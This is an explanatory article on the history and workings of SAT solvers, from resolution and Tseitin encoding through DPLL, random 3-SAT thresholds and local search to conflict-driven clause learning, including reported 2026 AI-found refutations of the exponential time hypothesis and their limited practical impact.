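# How SAT solvers became practical despite NP-completeness, and what their history suggests for neural network verification

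## The satisfiability problem and what NP-completeness says about it

A SAT solver is a computer program that takes a logical formula over true/false variables and decides whether some choice of values makes the formula true. The question it answers is the satisfiability problem, SAT for short. Engineers use SAT solvers to find errors in chip designs and in software, to draw up plans, and to work out which versions of software packages can live together on one machine. Mathematicians have used them too. One open problem that fell this way was whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all share a colour. (One can't.)

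SAT is NP-complete, which means roughly that a fast method for every formula would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, which people have looked for without success. Yet since about 2000, solvers have routinely settled industrial formulas with very many variables. People who want to prove that a neural network never misbehaves in some particular way also face an NP-complete search, and they have recently adopted many SAT techniques. Whether they can expect similar success depends partly on what NP-completeness rules out, which is less than people often assume.

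### Clauses and resolution

Take three variables, x, y and z. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or "not x". A clause is an OR of literals, so it is true as soon as one of its literals is. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, for example:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

An assignment makes each variable true or false, and it satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. This formula has three variables, so there are eight possible assignments, and two of them satisfy it. One makes x and z true and y false, and the other makes y true and x and z false. Either one proves that the formula is satisfiable.

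Adding the clauses (not x or y) and (x or z) makes a five-clause formula that is unsatisfiable. The first new clause excludes the satisfying assignment in which x is true, and the second excludes the only other one, in which x is false.

There is a way to reach that verdict without going through assignments at all. The resolution rule derives the clause (A or B) from the clauses (A or x) and (B or not x), where A and B stand for any further literals. The rule is safe because x has only one value. If x is false, A has to be true; if x is true, B has to be. On the five clauses it works like this:

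- (x or y) and (not x or y) give y.
- (x or z) and (not x or z) give z.
- y and (not y or not z) give (not z).
- z and (not z) give the empty clause.

The empty clause has no literals, so no assignment can make it true, and any formula that implies the empty clause is unsatisfiable. Resolution can derive the empty clause from every unsatisfiable CNF formula, though for some formulas even the shortest derivation is astronomically long. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, all the proof systems that correspond to the runs of modern solvers are based on resolution.

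### From circuits to clauses

Nobody designs a chip in CNF, so somebody has to translate. Multiplying out the brackets, as in school algebra, is correct but hopeless: an OR of n pairs, (x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) and so on, turns into 2ⁿ clauses. Grigori Tseitin's encoding avoids the explosion by giving the output of every gate a variable of its own and adding a few clauses that tie this variable to the gate's inputs. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, write out the clauses for an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z:

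(not x or z), (not y or z), (x or y or not z)

If either input is true, one of the two short clauses forces z to be true. If both are false, the long clause forces z to be false. An AND gate uses the same three clauses with every literal negated.

Suppose a chip contains the circuit "a OR (a AND b)", and an optimisation tool has replaced it with a bare wire that carries a. Did the tool break anything? Let g be the output of the AND gate and z the output of the OR gate. The whole check is then eight clauses:

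- for the AND gate, (not g or a), (not g or b) and (g or not a or not b);
- for the OR gate, (not a or z), (not g or z) and (a or g or not z);
- for the demand that the old output z and the new output a differ, (a or z) and (not a or not z).

A satisfying assignment would reveal a bug by giving values of a and b on which the two circuits disagree. Resolving (not a or z) with (not a or not z) gives (not a), so a must be false. Then (not g or a) requires g to be false, and (a or z) requires z to be true. These values make every literal in (a or g or not z) false. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the replacement is correct for all inputs, which is a stronger result than passing tests on some of them.

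The same method works for large designs because the encoding grows only in proportion to the circuit. It adds a variable for each gate, so with n inputs and m gates, the number of possible assignments rises from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. But the number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a formula is. The inputs determine the value of every gate, so the number of satisfying assignments stays the same, as Brunner and colleagues point out. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* adds that in practice extra variables can reduce the number of clauses and make the search faster.

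Systems that run over time need an extra step, called bounded model checking. An engineer makes k copies of the circuit, one for each tick of the clock, feeds the state that leaves each copy into the next, and adds the constraint that some copy reaches a forbidden state. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the system can reach a forbidden state within k steps, and a satisfying assignment shows how. A program that runs for a limited number of steps is also a series of operations on bits, so software can be checked the same way. Early formulas of this kind already had tens of thousands of variables and clauses.

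### Brute force, P and NP

The obvious algorithm tries every assignment. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tests a billion assignments a second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Faster hardware barely helps, because every extra variable doubles the work. A machine a million times as fast could handle only about 120 variables in the same time.

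Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, sorts problems by how the work grows. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as L² or L³. The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. SAT belongs to NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate, and checking one means reading through the clauses once. (An unsatisfiable answer comes with no certificate of that sort, at least no obvious one.)

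A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. The circuit check above was a small example. If A reduces to B, a fast program for B gives a fast program for A. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT.

Tseitin's encoding makes the idea of the proof easy to see. Every problem in NP has, by definition, a program that checks certificates in polynomial time. We can unroll the run of that program into a circuit, one layer per step, as in bounded model checking. We then fix the input bits that describe the problem instance, leave the certificate bits free, and require the final output to be "accept". The resulting formula has polynomial size and is satisfiable exactly when some certificate passes the check, that is, when the answer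 is yes.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP can be reduced to it in polynomial time. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

### The worst case, and growth

If P and NP differ, the NP-completeness of SAT implies only that, for every correct SAT program and every polynomial p, there are infinitely many formulas on which the program takes more than p(L) steps, where L is the length of the formula.

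It leaves open which formulas those are. They may depend on the program, and none of them need come from chip design. The term "NP-complete" applies to an infinite collection of inputs, not to a single formula, because for any one formula there is a program that prints the right answer in one step. Changing the collection can change whether the problem is NP-complete. If every clause has at most two literals, as in the five-clause formula above, SAT is solvable in polynomial time. With three literals per clause (3-SAT), it is NP-complete. Formulas from industry are also a collection, but nobody has managed to define it, and researchers still disagree about why these formulas are so often easy.

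NP-completeness also settles nothing about formulas of a given size. An exponential program that took 1.0001ⁿ steps on n variables would finish a formula with 100,000 variables in about 22,000 steps, while a polynomial program that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless at ten variables. Both examples are artificial, and people usually defend "polynomial" as a stand-in for "practical" because such cases don't come up. That's fair for most textbook algorithms, but in October 2026 such a case came up for SAT itself.

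### The exponential time hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it would not rule out algorithms much faster than 2ⁿ. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH): there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with n variables. Better algorithms might reduce the exponent from n to a third or a hundredth of n, but never below cn. Theorists have since derived hundreds of results showing that, if ETH holds, some other problem has no algorithm faster than a given bound.

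ETH is false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (26 October 2026) announced a refutation by one of the company's models. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Other people soon produced simpler proofs, and by late November John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) had pointed to another.

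Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time in OpenAI's paper is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where the O hides an unspecified constant multiplier. Divide the exponent by n and what remains is log log n / √(log n), up to that constant. This fraction sinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any c one cares to name, and that is enough to kill the hypothesis. It sinks extremely slowly.

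The method bears little resemblance to a solver's search. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of it, which counts satisfying assignments, with a tiny example. The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) has five satisfying assignments. Its clauses share x₂, so one can't treat them separately. The example replaces x₂ in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) times x₂ plus T times x₃. At T = 0 this is the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only x₃, so the formula splits into two independent parts and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T, so its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to recover the 5 at T = 0. The full algorithm does this for large formulas with curves of high degree, and most of the work is in limiting the computation needed for the slopes. OpenAI gets its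 best bound from a related method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the original paper's parameters that the algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits (the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81). Dias and Lima arrive at the same threshold and trace it to the algorithm's recursion, whose number of levels is the base-2 logarithm of the input size, divided by 131,072 and rounded down. For smaller inputs this is zero, so the recursion never starts and the program sums over all assignments. Even above the threshold, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof's bound on the running time stays above 2ⁿ until the logarithm exceeds a billion.

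Someone might improve the constants, but the bound would still be too weak to be useful in practice. Even if the hidden constant were 1, which is far more favorable than anything in the proof, the guarantee for a million variables would improve only from $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps to roughly $2^{706{,}000}$.

Existing tools are unaffected. Dias and Lima examined a standard set of random benchmark formulas with 20 to 250 variables. OpenAI's algorithm would handle all of them by direct summation, which at 50 variables means summing over 2⁵⁰ assignments, while existing counting programs routinely handle formulas of that size. They also proved that the blending method, in the version they explain, takes more than polynomial time even on a simple chain of clauses, (x₁ or not x₂), (x₂ or not x₃) and so on, whose satisfying assignments a trivial program can count in linear time. The proof assumes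 a particular way of measuring the work and does not cover the network method. The method improves on 2ⁿ by balancing amounts of work that are present in every formula, whereas a practical solver exploits the special features of each formula.

Even the theoretical consequences are limited. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the results that relied on ETH still follow, with a slightly smaller exponent, from an older and weaker conjecture. This conjecture, from 1990, states that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length $L$ in $2^{L^c}$ steps for any fixed $c < 1$. The new algorithms don't contradict it. They also don't give faster algorithms for problems such as the travelling salesman problem, according to Computational Complexity, because the reduction to 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

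So the largest advance in decades on the worst case of SAT did not help any practical user. Progress in practice had long had just as little effect on the theory. Solvers were handling formulas with tens of thousands of variables by the early 2000s, but this was not evidence against ETH, which concerns the hardest formulas of each size rather than the ones engineers happen to have. P versus NP is still open, and resolving it might not help practical users either. A proof that the classes differ would confirm that hard formulas exist, which researchers already assume, and a polynomial-time algorithm could have constants like the ones Szeider found.

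## Backtracking search with unit propagation (DPLL)

The search procedure behind today's solvers began as a subroutine for proving theorems of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", by computer. In 1960, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam described a method in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* that turns the negation of a theorem into a growing list of clauses. The theorem holds if the list ever becomes unsatisfiable, so they needed a way to test long CNF formulas. An earlier program by Paul Gilmore did this by multiplying out the brackets, and on one example it ran for 21 minutes on an IBM 704 without a result.

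### Eliminating a variable

Davis and Putnam simplify a formula by applying two quickly computed rules until neither applies. When all literals of a clause but one are false, unit propagation sets the last one to true, and it repeats this until nothing more follows. The pure literal rule covers variables that occur only with negation or only without it, which can safely be given the value that makes all those occurrences true.

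When neither rule applies, the procedure eliminates a variable x. It resolves every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x", adds the results (the resolvents), and deletes the original clauses. The new formula has a solution exactly when the old one did. Any solution to the old formula satisfies the resolvents, because they follow from the deleted clauses. For the other direction, suppose the clauses with x are (A₁ or x), (A₂ or x) and so on, and the clauses with "not x" are (B₁ or not x), (B₂ or not x) and so on. A solution to the new formula satisfies every resolvent (Aᵢ or Bⱼ). If every Aᵢ is true, setting x to false satisfies the deleted clauses. If some Aᵢ is false, every Bⱼ must be true, so setting x to true satisfies them.

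Davis and Putnam pointed out that their method needs at most 2(R − 1) steps for R variables, but the formula can grow at each step, which makes later steps slower. Without that growth, the method would solve SAT in polynomial time, which Cook showed eleven years later would imply P = NP. If x occurs in ten clauses and "not x" in ten others, eliminating x removes those 20 clauses and can add 100. The new clauses also tend to be longer, since two clauses of three literals can produce one of four. The next variable may then occur in dozens of clauses, and in the worst case the formula grows exponentially.

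They expected this growth to be rare in practice. Their main example seemed to support that expectation but did not test it. They refuted Gilmore's troublesome example by hand in under half an hour, but the printed calculation uses only unit propagation, never the elimination rule, which can make formulas grow.

### Splitting instead

George Logemann and Donald Loveland tested the procedure by programming it for an IBM 704 at New York University. The machine's fast memory held 32,768 words, and the program needed one word for every literal in the formula. Davis, Logemann and Loveland reported in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (1962) that elimination quickly increased the number and length of the clauses. Many of the new clauses were duplicates. Deleting them helped a little, but harder problems still filled the memory.

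So they replaced elimination with splitting, which takes a variable x and produces two formulas, one in which x is true and one in which it is false. The original is unsatisfiable if and only if both of these are. Setting x to true removes every clause that contains x and deletes "not x" from the rest, so each new formula is smaller than the original. The program worked on one formula and saved the other to magnetic tape, reading back the most recently saved one first. A second advantage of splitting is that it shortens clauses, so it often creates new unit clauses to propagate, which elimination seldom does.

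Davis (2001) recalls in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that all four rules, including splitting, were already in an unpublished report that he and Putnam wrote for the US National Security Agency in 1958, before the program was written. Both versions have since been called the "Davis-Putnam procedure", which causes confusion. The splitting version is now usually called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland.

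Gilmore's example now took under two minutes. The program could handle 1,000 to 2,000 "lines" (small groups of clauses generated by the theorem prover), while earlier programs had managed 10 or 20. It still failed to prove that a left inverse in a group is also a right inverse, because the proof required at least 3,003 lines, most of them irrelevant, and the program ran out of room at about 1,300. Research on theorem proving therefore turned to avoiding irrelevant lines. Davis later called it "rather naive" to have thought that satisfiability testing was the main obstacle.

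### The algorithm, and a run

In modern terms, DPLL keeps one partial assignment and extends or retracts it:

1. **Unit propagation.** Set every literal that is the last hope of its clause to true, until nothing more follows. If all literals of some clause are false (a conflict), go to step 4.
2. **Pure literals.** If a variable occurs with only one sign in the clauses that are not yet true, give it the value that makes them true.
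3. **Decision.** If every clause is true, answer "satisfiable". Otherwise choose an unassigned variable, give it a value, and return to step 1.
4. **Backtrack.** Find the latest decision whose opposite value is still untried. Undo it and everything after it, set the variable to the opposite value, and return to step 1. If there is no such decision, answer "unsatisfiable".

The formula itself never grows, so memory is no longer a problem. The price is time.

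Here is a formula with seven clauses:

- c1 (not x or y)
- c2 (not x or z)
- c3 (not y or not z or w)
- c4 (not y or not w)
- c5 (x or u)
- c6 (not u or not b)
- c7 (a or w)

This demonstration skips step 2, the pure literal rule, because that rule alone would solve the formula (a is never negated, b always is, and the rest follows). Most modern solvers also leave the rule out of their search because it requires a running count of every literal's occurrences.

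In this example, 1 means true and 0 means false, and the solver decides a = 1 and then b = 1. The decision level of a value is the number of decisions in force when the solver sets it.

| Value | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 | decision |
| b = 1 | 2 | decision |
| u = 0 | 2 | c6, since b = 1 |
| x = 1 | 2 | c5, since u = 0 |
| y = 1 | 2 | c1, since x = 1 |
| z = 1 | 2 | c2, since x = 1 |
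| w = 1 | 2 | c3, since y = z = 1 |
| conflict | 2 | c4 is false, since y = w = 1 |

One decision has settled five other variables, which is why unit propagation matters. The solver now undoes level 2 and sets b = 0. That makes c6 true and forces nothing else, so the solver needs another decision, say x = 1. Then y, z and w become 1 as before, and c4 fails again. The solver flips x to 0, c5 gives u = 1, and y = 0 makes the remaining clauses true, so the formula is satisfiable.

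The second failure was wasted work, because clauses c1 to c4 rule out x = 1 on their own and contain neither a nor b. But after the first conflict, DPLL retained only that b = 1 had failed.

Here the wasted work is one extra conflict. Adding the clauses (x or v) and (x or not v) makes x = 0 fail too, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If a solver starts by deciding 20 variables from an unrelated part of a larger formula, it may have to repeat both failures under every setting of those variables, more than a million times. Deciding x first would avoid this repetition, but the solver has no way to identify x as the cause. Davis, Logemann and Loveland suspected that the choice of variable was "quite critical", though their program took the first one in its table. The more reliable fix is to record "not x" after the first failure, which is the idea of clause learning. DPLL keeps no such record.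 As a proof method, it amounts to tree-like resolution, in which a derived clause must be derived again each time it is used.

### Random formulas and local search

For more than thirty years, DPLL remained the standard complete method, meaning one that always reaches a correct answer given enough time. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, people in the 1990s used such solvers for puzzles, Latin squares and similar problems, and for random formulas. These problems were small by later standards, and a few hundred variables was a lot for the hardest random formulas.

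A random 3-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses. Each clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2. Researchers liked these formulas because they were easy to generate in any quantity and because changing the ratio m/n changed their difficulty. In the early 1990s they found that as this ratio increases, DPLL's effort rises to a sharp peak at about 4.26 clauses per variable and then falls. K-Dense's *The Satisfiability Phase Transition of Uniform Random 3-SAT* (2026) reproduces the pattern with a DPLL solver written from scratch. At low ratios there are many solutions, and the solver soon reaches one. At high ratios nearly every decision sets off a chain of propagation that ends in a conflict, so the solver abandons each branch early. Near the peak, solutions are rare or absent, and the solver has to search deep into a branch before it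 can rule it out.

The peak coincides with the point at which random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. A rough estimate of that point is easy. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

The average number of solutions tends to zero once the ratio of clauses to variables, m/n, exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at a lower ratio, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions inflate the average. Physicists who study disordered magnets predicted that the switch occurs at about 4.267.

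Proving any of this took decades. Even the existence of a fixed threshold was open until 2026, because no one had ruled out that the switch kept drifting as n grew. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, credits the first proof to Carenini and a second to OpenAI. The second proof uses "frozen" variables, which have the same value in every satisfying assignment. A new random clause makes the formula unsatisfiable only if all its variables are frozen to the wrong values. If f of the n variables are frozen, this has probability (f/2n)³ in the slightly simplified model that the proof uses. The proof shows that f is on average at most of order the cube root of n, so the number of clauses at which a growing formula becomes unsatisfiable varies little from one formula to the next. A further argument shows that the threshold converges to a fixed value.

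Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that the 3-SAT threshold is at most 4.26678429403, the value physicists predicted. Analyses of simple algorithms have given a lower bound of only 3.52, according to Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, gives an exact but complicated formula for the threshold, and whether it yields 4.267 for 3-SAT is still open.

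Local search was a rival to DPLL for satisfiable formulas. It starts with a random assignment to all the variables and changes it to repair false clauses. GSAT, published in 1992, repeatedly flips the variable that leaves the fewest false clauses, even if the number doesn't fall, and starts afresh after a set number of flips. On the seven-clause formula, suppose it starts with every variable at 1, so that c4 and c6 are false. Flipping b repairs c6. No single flip then reduces the number of false clauses, but flipping x doesn't increase it, and flipping y after that repairs c4. WalkSAT, GSAT's successor, picks a false clause at random and flips one of its variables, sometimes the best one and sometimes an arbitrary one. These programs found solutions to random formulas several times larger than DPLL could handle and did well on planning problems.

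Local search can't prove that no solution exists. Panchenko's theorem implies that, above the threshold, even the best assignment to a large random formula almost always leaves some fixed fraction of the clauses false. A local search on such a formula can't succeed, but its failure looks the same as bad luck on a formula that has a solution. This is a serious limitation for engineers who check circuits, because local search can find bugs but can't show that there are none. To show that, they needed a complete solver.

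### The return of elimination

Variable elimination came back in 2005 with SatELite, a program by Niklas Eén and Armin Biere that simplifies a formula before the search starts. It eliminates a variable only if doing so does not increase the number of clauses. In formulas from circuits, many of the gate variables meet this condition.

Take the check of "a OR (a AND b)" against a bare wire a. It had eight clauses, five of which contain g, the output of the AND gate:

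- (g or not a or not b) and (a or g or not z)
- (not g or a), (not g or b) and (not g or z)

Two clauses against three make six resolvents. Three of them contain some variable together with its own negation, so they are always true and can go. The others are (not a or not b or z), (a or not z) and (a or b or not z). Five clauses have become three. The first of these is redundant, because the formula already contains the stronger clause (not a or z), and (a or not z) makes the last one redundant as well. Four short clauses on a and z remain of the original eight:

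(not a or z), (a or not z), (a or z), (not a or not z)

These exclude all four combinations of values, and both b and the gate are gone. If the formula were satisfiable, the solver would work out the values of the eliminated variables at the end, using the same argument that justified eliminating them.

MiniSat, a small open-source solver, used SatELite when it beat every competitor in 2005. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* attributes the win partly to SatELite and partly to a method for shortening learned clauses, so it is hard to say how much variable elimination contributed alone. Later solvers such as Lingeling also interrupt the search to simplify the formula, which is called inprocessing. By then the solver may have permanently fixed some variables and learned new clauses, and a variable that was impractical to eliminate at the start may have become easy to eliminate. Some other simplifications,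 such as detecting parity constraints buried in the clauses, are so slow that solvers limit the time spent on them before returning to the search.

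## Learning a new clause from each conflict (CDCL)

On the seven-clause formula, DPLL reached the same contradiction twice because after the first conflict it recorded only that b = 1 had failed. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) works out which values caused a conflict and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Two solvers of the mid-1990s, GRASP and relsat, brought the method to SAT, and today's leading solvers for industrial formulas are built around it.

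### The trail and the implication graph

A CDCL solver keeps its current assignment in a list called the trail, in the order it set the values. Beside each value it stores the decision level. If unit propagation forced the value, the solver also stores the reason clause, which is the clause whose other literals were all false. Decisions have no reason clause. The table of the DPLL run, which ended with the conflict in c4, is an example of a trail.

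The reasons define the implication graph. It has a node for every value on the trail, and an arrow from one value to another if the first helped to force the second. The reason for w = 1, for instance, is c3, (not y or not z or w), which forced w only because y and z were both 1. So w = 1 has arrows coming in from y = 1 and z = 1. The whole graph is small:

- b = 1 → u = 0 → x = 1
- x = 1 → y = 1, and x = 1 → z = 1
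- y = 1 and z = 1 → w = 1
- y = 1 and w = 1 → the conflict in c4

No arrow leaves a = 1, so the first decision did not contribute to the conflict. Every path from the latest decision, b = 1, to the conflict goes through u = 0 and x = 1. A value assigned at the current level that lies on every such path is a unique implication point (UIP), so b = 1, u = 0 and x = 1 are all UIPs. x = 1 is the *first* UIP because it is closest to the conflict.

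### Conflict analysis

The solver doesn't need to draw the graph. It works backwards along the trail, using resolution:

1. Start with the clause whose literals are all false.
2. If exactly one of its literals got its value at the current decision level, stop. This is the learned clause.
3. Otherwise, pick the literal whose variable the solver set last, resolve the clause with the reason for that value, and return to step 2 with the result.

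On the example, this takes three resolutions:

| Clause | Set last | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c4 (not y or not w) | w | c3 (not y or not z or w) | (not y or not z) |
| (not y or not z) | z | c2 (not x or z) | (not y or not x) |
| (not y or not x) | y | c1 (not x or y) | (not x) |

The solver learns the clause "not x". After learning a clause, the solver jumps back to the highest decision level among the clause's literals, excluding the one the clause will force. It undoes everything after that level and makes the forced literal true. The clause "not x" has no other literals, so the solver goes back to level 0, where values don't depend on any decision. This undoes both decisions and permanently sets x to 0. Then c5 forces u = 1 and c6 forces b = 0, so one conflict has permanently settled three of the seven variables. If the solver now decides a = 1 and y = 0, every clause is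 true.

The learned clause doesn't mention b, even though the decision b = 1 started the whole chain. Resolving "not x" with c5 would have given u, and resolving u with c6 would have given "not b". The formula implies both "not x" and "not b", but "not x" is stronger because propagation derives b = 0 from x = 0, as above, while it derives nothing from b = 0, as the DPLL run showed.

Mitchell's mid-2000s primer on SAT solvers describes several places where the analysis could stop, including the decision itself. In tests in the solver Chaff, the clause from the first UIP was the most useful single clause to record.

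Most learned clauses have more than one literal. Suppose c1 were (not a or not x or y). The same decisions would lead to the same conflict, but the last resolution would give (not a or not x). Since a = 1 belongs to level 1, the solver would return to level 1, keep a = 1 and set x = 0. If it had made 20 unrelated decisions between a and b, it would jump from level 22 straight to level 1. This jump, called backjumping, discards the unrelated decisions along with the harmful one. The unrelated decisions may have been good, but the solver can make them again.

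### Why the answers are right and the search ends

Every learned clause comes from resolving clauses of the formula with each other or with earlier learned clauses. The formula therefore implies each learned clause, and adding one can't remove a satisfying assignment. Decisions influence which clauses the solver resolves, but the derivation never uses them as premises. The conclusion DPLL draws from a failure is weaker, since "b = 1 failed" holds only while a = 1.

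Conflict analysis is also guaranteed to terminate. When propagation forces a value at the current level, the reason clause must contain another literal from that level, or the solver would have forced the value at an earlier level. Each resolution therefore replaces one current-level literal with others set before it, so the process stops at the decision at the latest.

It is less obvious that the whole search terminates. DPLL ends because it crosses off both values of each decision, but CDCL keeps no such record and discards large parts of its assignment. Mitchell proves that CDCL still can't go round in circles. The proof lists the number of variables set at each level, starting from level 0, and compares these lists in dictionary order, so the first differing entry decides which ranks higher. Just before the conflict in the example, the list was (0, 1, 6). After the jump it is (1), which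 ranks higher because its first entry is higher, even though the later entries are gone. In general, a jump to some level leaves the entries before it unchanged and raises that level's entry by one. Decisions and propagation also move the list up the order. There are only finitely many lists, so the search has to end.

For the proof to hold, the solver needs to keep only the learned clauses that are currently reasons. The proof also assumes that the solver never restarts, since a restart empties the higher levels without adding anything at level 0.

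A conflict at level 0 involves no decisions, so it proves the formula unsatisfiable. Clause learning can save a great deal of work on the earlier example with the extra clauses (x or v) and (x or not v), where DPLL might repeat the same failures a million times. Whatever decisions it has made, a CDCL solver learns "not x" from its first conflict, returns to level 0, derives v = 1 from the first extra clause and finds the second one false. This second conflict proves the formula unsatisfiable.

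*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* points out that CDCL is no longer a pure backtracking search. A DPLL solver that stored learned clauses would still search a tree, trying the opposite value after each failed decision and using the clauses to cut off branches. CDCL has no second branch to try, because the learned clause determines which variable changes value, and the solver may never have decided that variable, as with x. CDCL can also use a derived clause any number of times in a proof, which on some formulas makes its proofs exponentially shorter than DPLL's tree-like ones.

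Mitchell adds that the scheme does not require unit propagation. Any efficient way of deriving values works if it produces a suitable clause to explain each conflict, and some neural network verifiers have since used other methods.

### GRASP and relsat

The idea came from research on constraint satisfaction problems, in which each variable takes one of finitely many values and constraints restrict the combinations. SAT is the special case with two values. By 1977, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman had written a circuit-analysis program that traced contradictions back to the assumptions behind them. Later programs recorded failed combinations, known as "nogoods", and skipped decisions that had played no part in a failure. If the clause that explains why x = 1 failed doesn't contain x, then x = 0 would fail for the same reason, so the program can skip it.

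*GRASP* (Marques-Silva and Sakallah, 1996) combined these ideas with unit propagation. It introduced unique implication points (UIPs), which let the solver trace a conflict to a propagated value such as x = 1 rather than only to decisions. Marques-Silva and Sakallah thought of a conflict as a symptom of a missing clause. Their 1999 journal version proved that if a satisfiable formula contained all the strongest clauses it implies, unit propagation would prevent every conflict. There can be exponentially many such clauses, so GRASP adds only those whose absence has just caused a conflict.

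The main test of GRASP used 325 formulas, each encoding the problem of finding an input that would reveal a given manufacturing fault in a chip. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per formula, GRASP solved all of them in a total of just over five minutes. POSIT, a highly tuned DPLL solver, solved 240, and TEGUS, a program designed for generating such tests, solved 187. On dubois100, a formula from another collection, GRASP made jumps of up to 67 levels and finished in 26 seconds, while the other two programs ran out of time.

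GRASP was slower on some formulas. It took 9,844 seconds on a group of ten that POSIT solved in 72, and on one satisfiable formula it stopped without an answer after 88,325 backtracks, while the others took about 20 seconds. Where POSIT was faster, GRASP usually did a similar amount of searching but took longer on each step. Marques Silva and Sakallah suggested reserving GRASP for formulas that simpler programs couldn't solve quickly. The comparison was also between whole programs that chose variables in different ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

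Bayardo and Schrag (1997), in *Using CSP Look-Back Techniques to Solve Real-World SAT Instances*, ran a cleaner experiment by switching backjumping and learning on and off within a single program. They ran each version 100 times per formula, with different random seeds and a ten-minute limit. The table gives the share of runs that failed and the average time of the successful ones on three hard formulas, two about circuit faults and one about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

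| Version | bf1355-075 | ssa2670-141 | hanoi4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 100% failed | 100% failed | 100% failed |
| Backjumping only | 0% failed, 115 s | 23% failed, 415 s | 94% failed, 325 s |
| Also keeps clauses of up to 4 variables | 0% failed, 0.5 s | 4% failed, 278 s | 79% failed, 227 s |
| Also keeps "relevant" clauses | 0% failed, 0.6 s | 0% failed, 46 s | 1% failed, 183 s |

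Backjumping helped on its own, but learning helped more, and the choice of which clauses to keep also mattered. The last version, relsat, keeps a clause of any length as long as at most four of its variables have changed value since the solver derived it, so even a long clause can remain while the search stays close to the assignment that produced it.

Unlike local search, Relsat could also prove that a planning problem had no shorter plan. This took between one and three and a half minutes on each of two problems. A DPLL solver with backjumping but no learning took more than three hours on one of them and was still running after twelve hours on the other.

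But relsat never solved some satisfiable circuit-design formulas that were trivial for WalkSAT, and Bayardo and Schrag had found in earlier work that learning helped little on random 3-SAT formulas. According to them, random formulas do imply short clauses, but deriving these seems to take long chains of reasoning. Formulas from applications often contain subproblems where short, useful clauses can be derived in only a few resolution steps. This difference was an early hint about why solvers would do so much better on industrial formulas than on random ones.

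### Making learned clauses shorter

A shorter clause takes less memory and forces a value sooner, because fewer of its literals have to become false first. Conflict analysis often leaves unneeded literals in the learned clause.

Extend the example again. Let c1 be (not a or not x or y) as before, change c2 to (not e or not x or z), and add the clause (not a or e). The decision a = 1 now forces e = 1 at level 1. After b = 1 the usual conflict follows, and the analysis yields

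(not a or not e or not x)

Since a = 1 forced e = 1, "not e" is unnecessary in the learned clause. Resolving that clause with (not a or e) removes "not e" and leaves (not a or not x).

This works whenever the other literals of the reason are already in the learned clause. A more thorough version follows the reasons further back and removes a literal if every chain ends at literals in the clause. Sörensson and Biere note in *Minimizing Learned Clauses* (2009) that MiniSat had been doing this since 2005 and that most other solvers had copied it before anyone described it properly in print. Removing these literals saves memory and speeds up the search.

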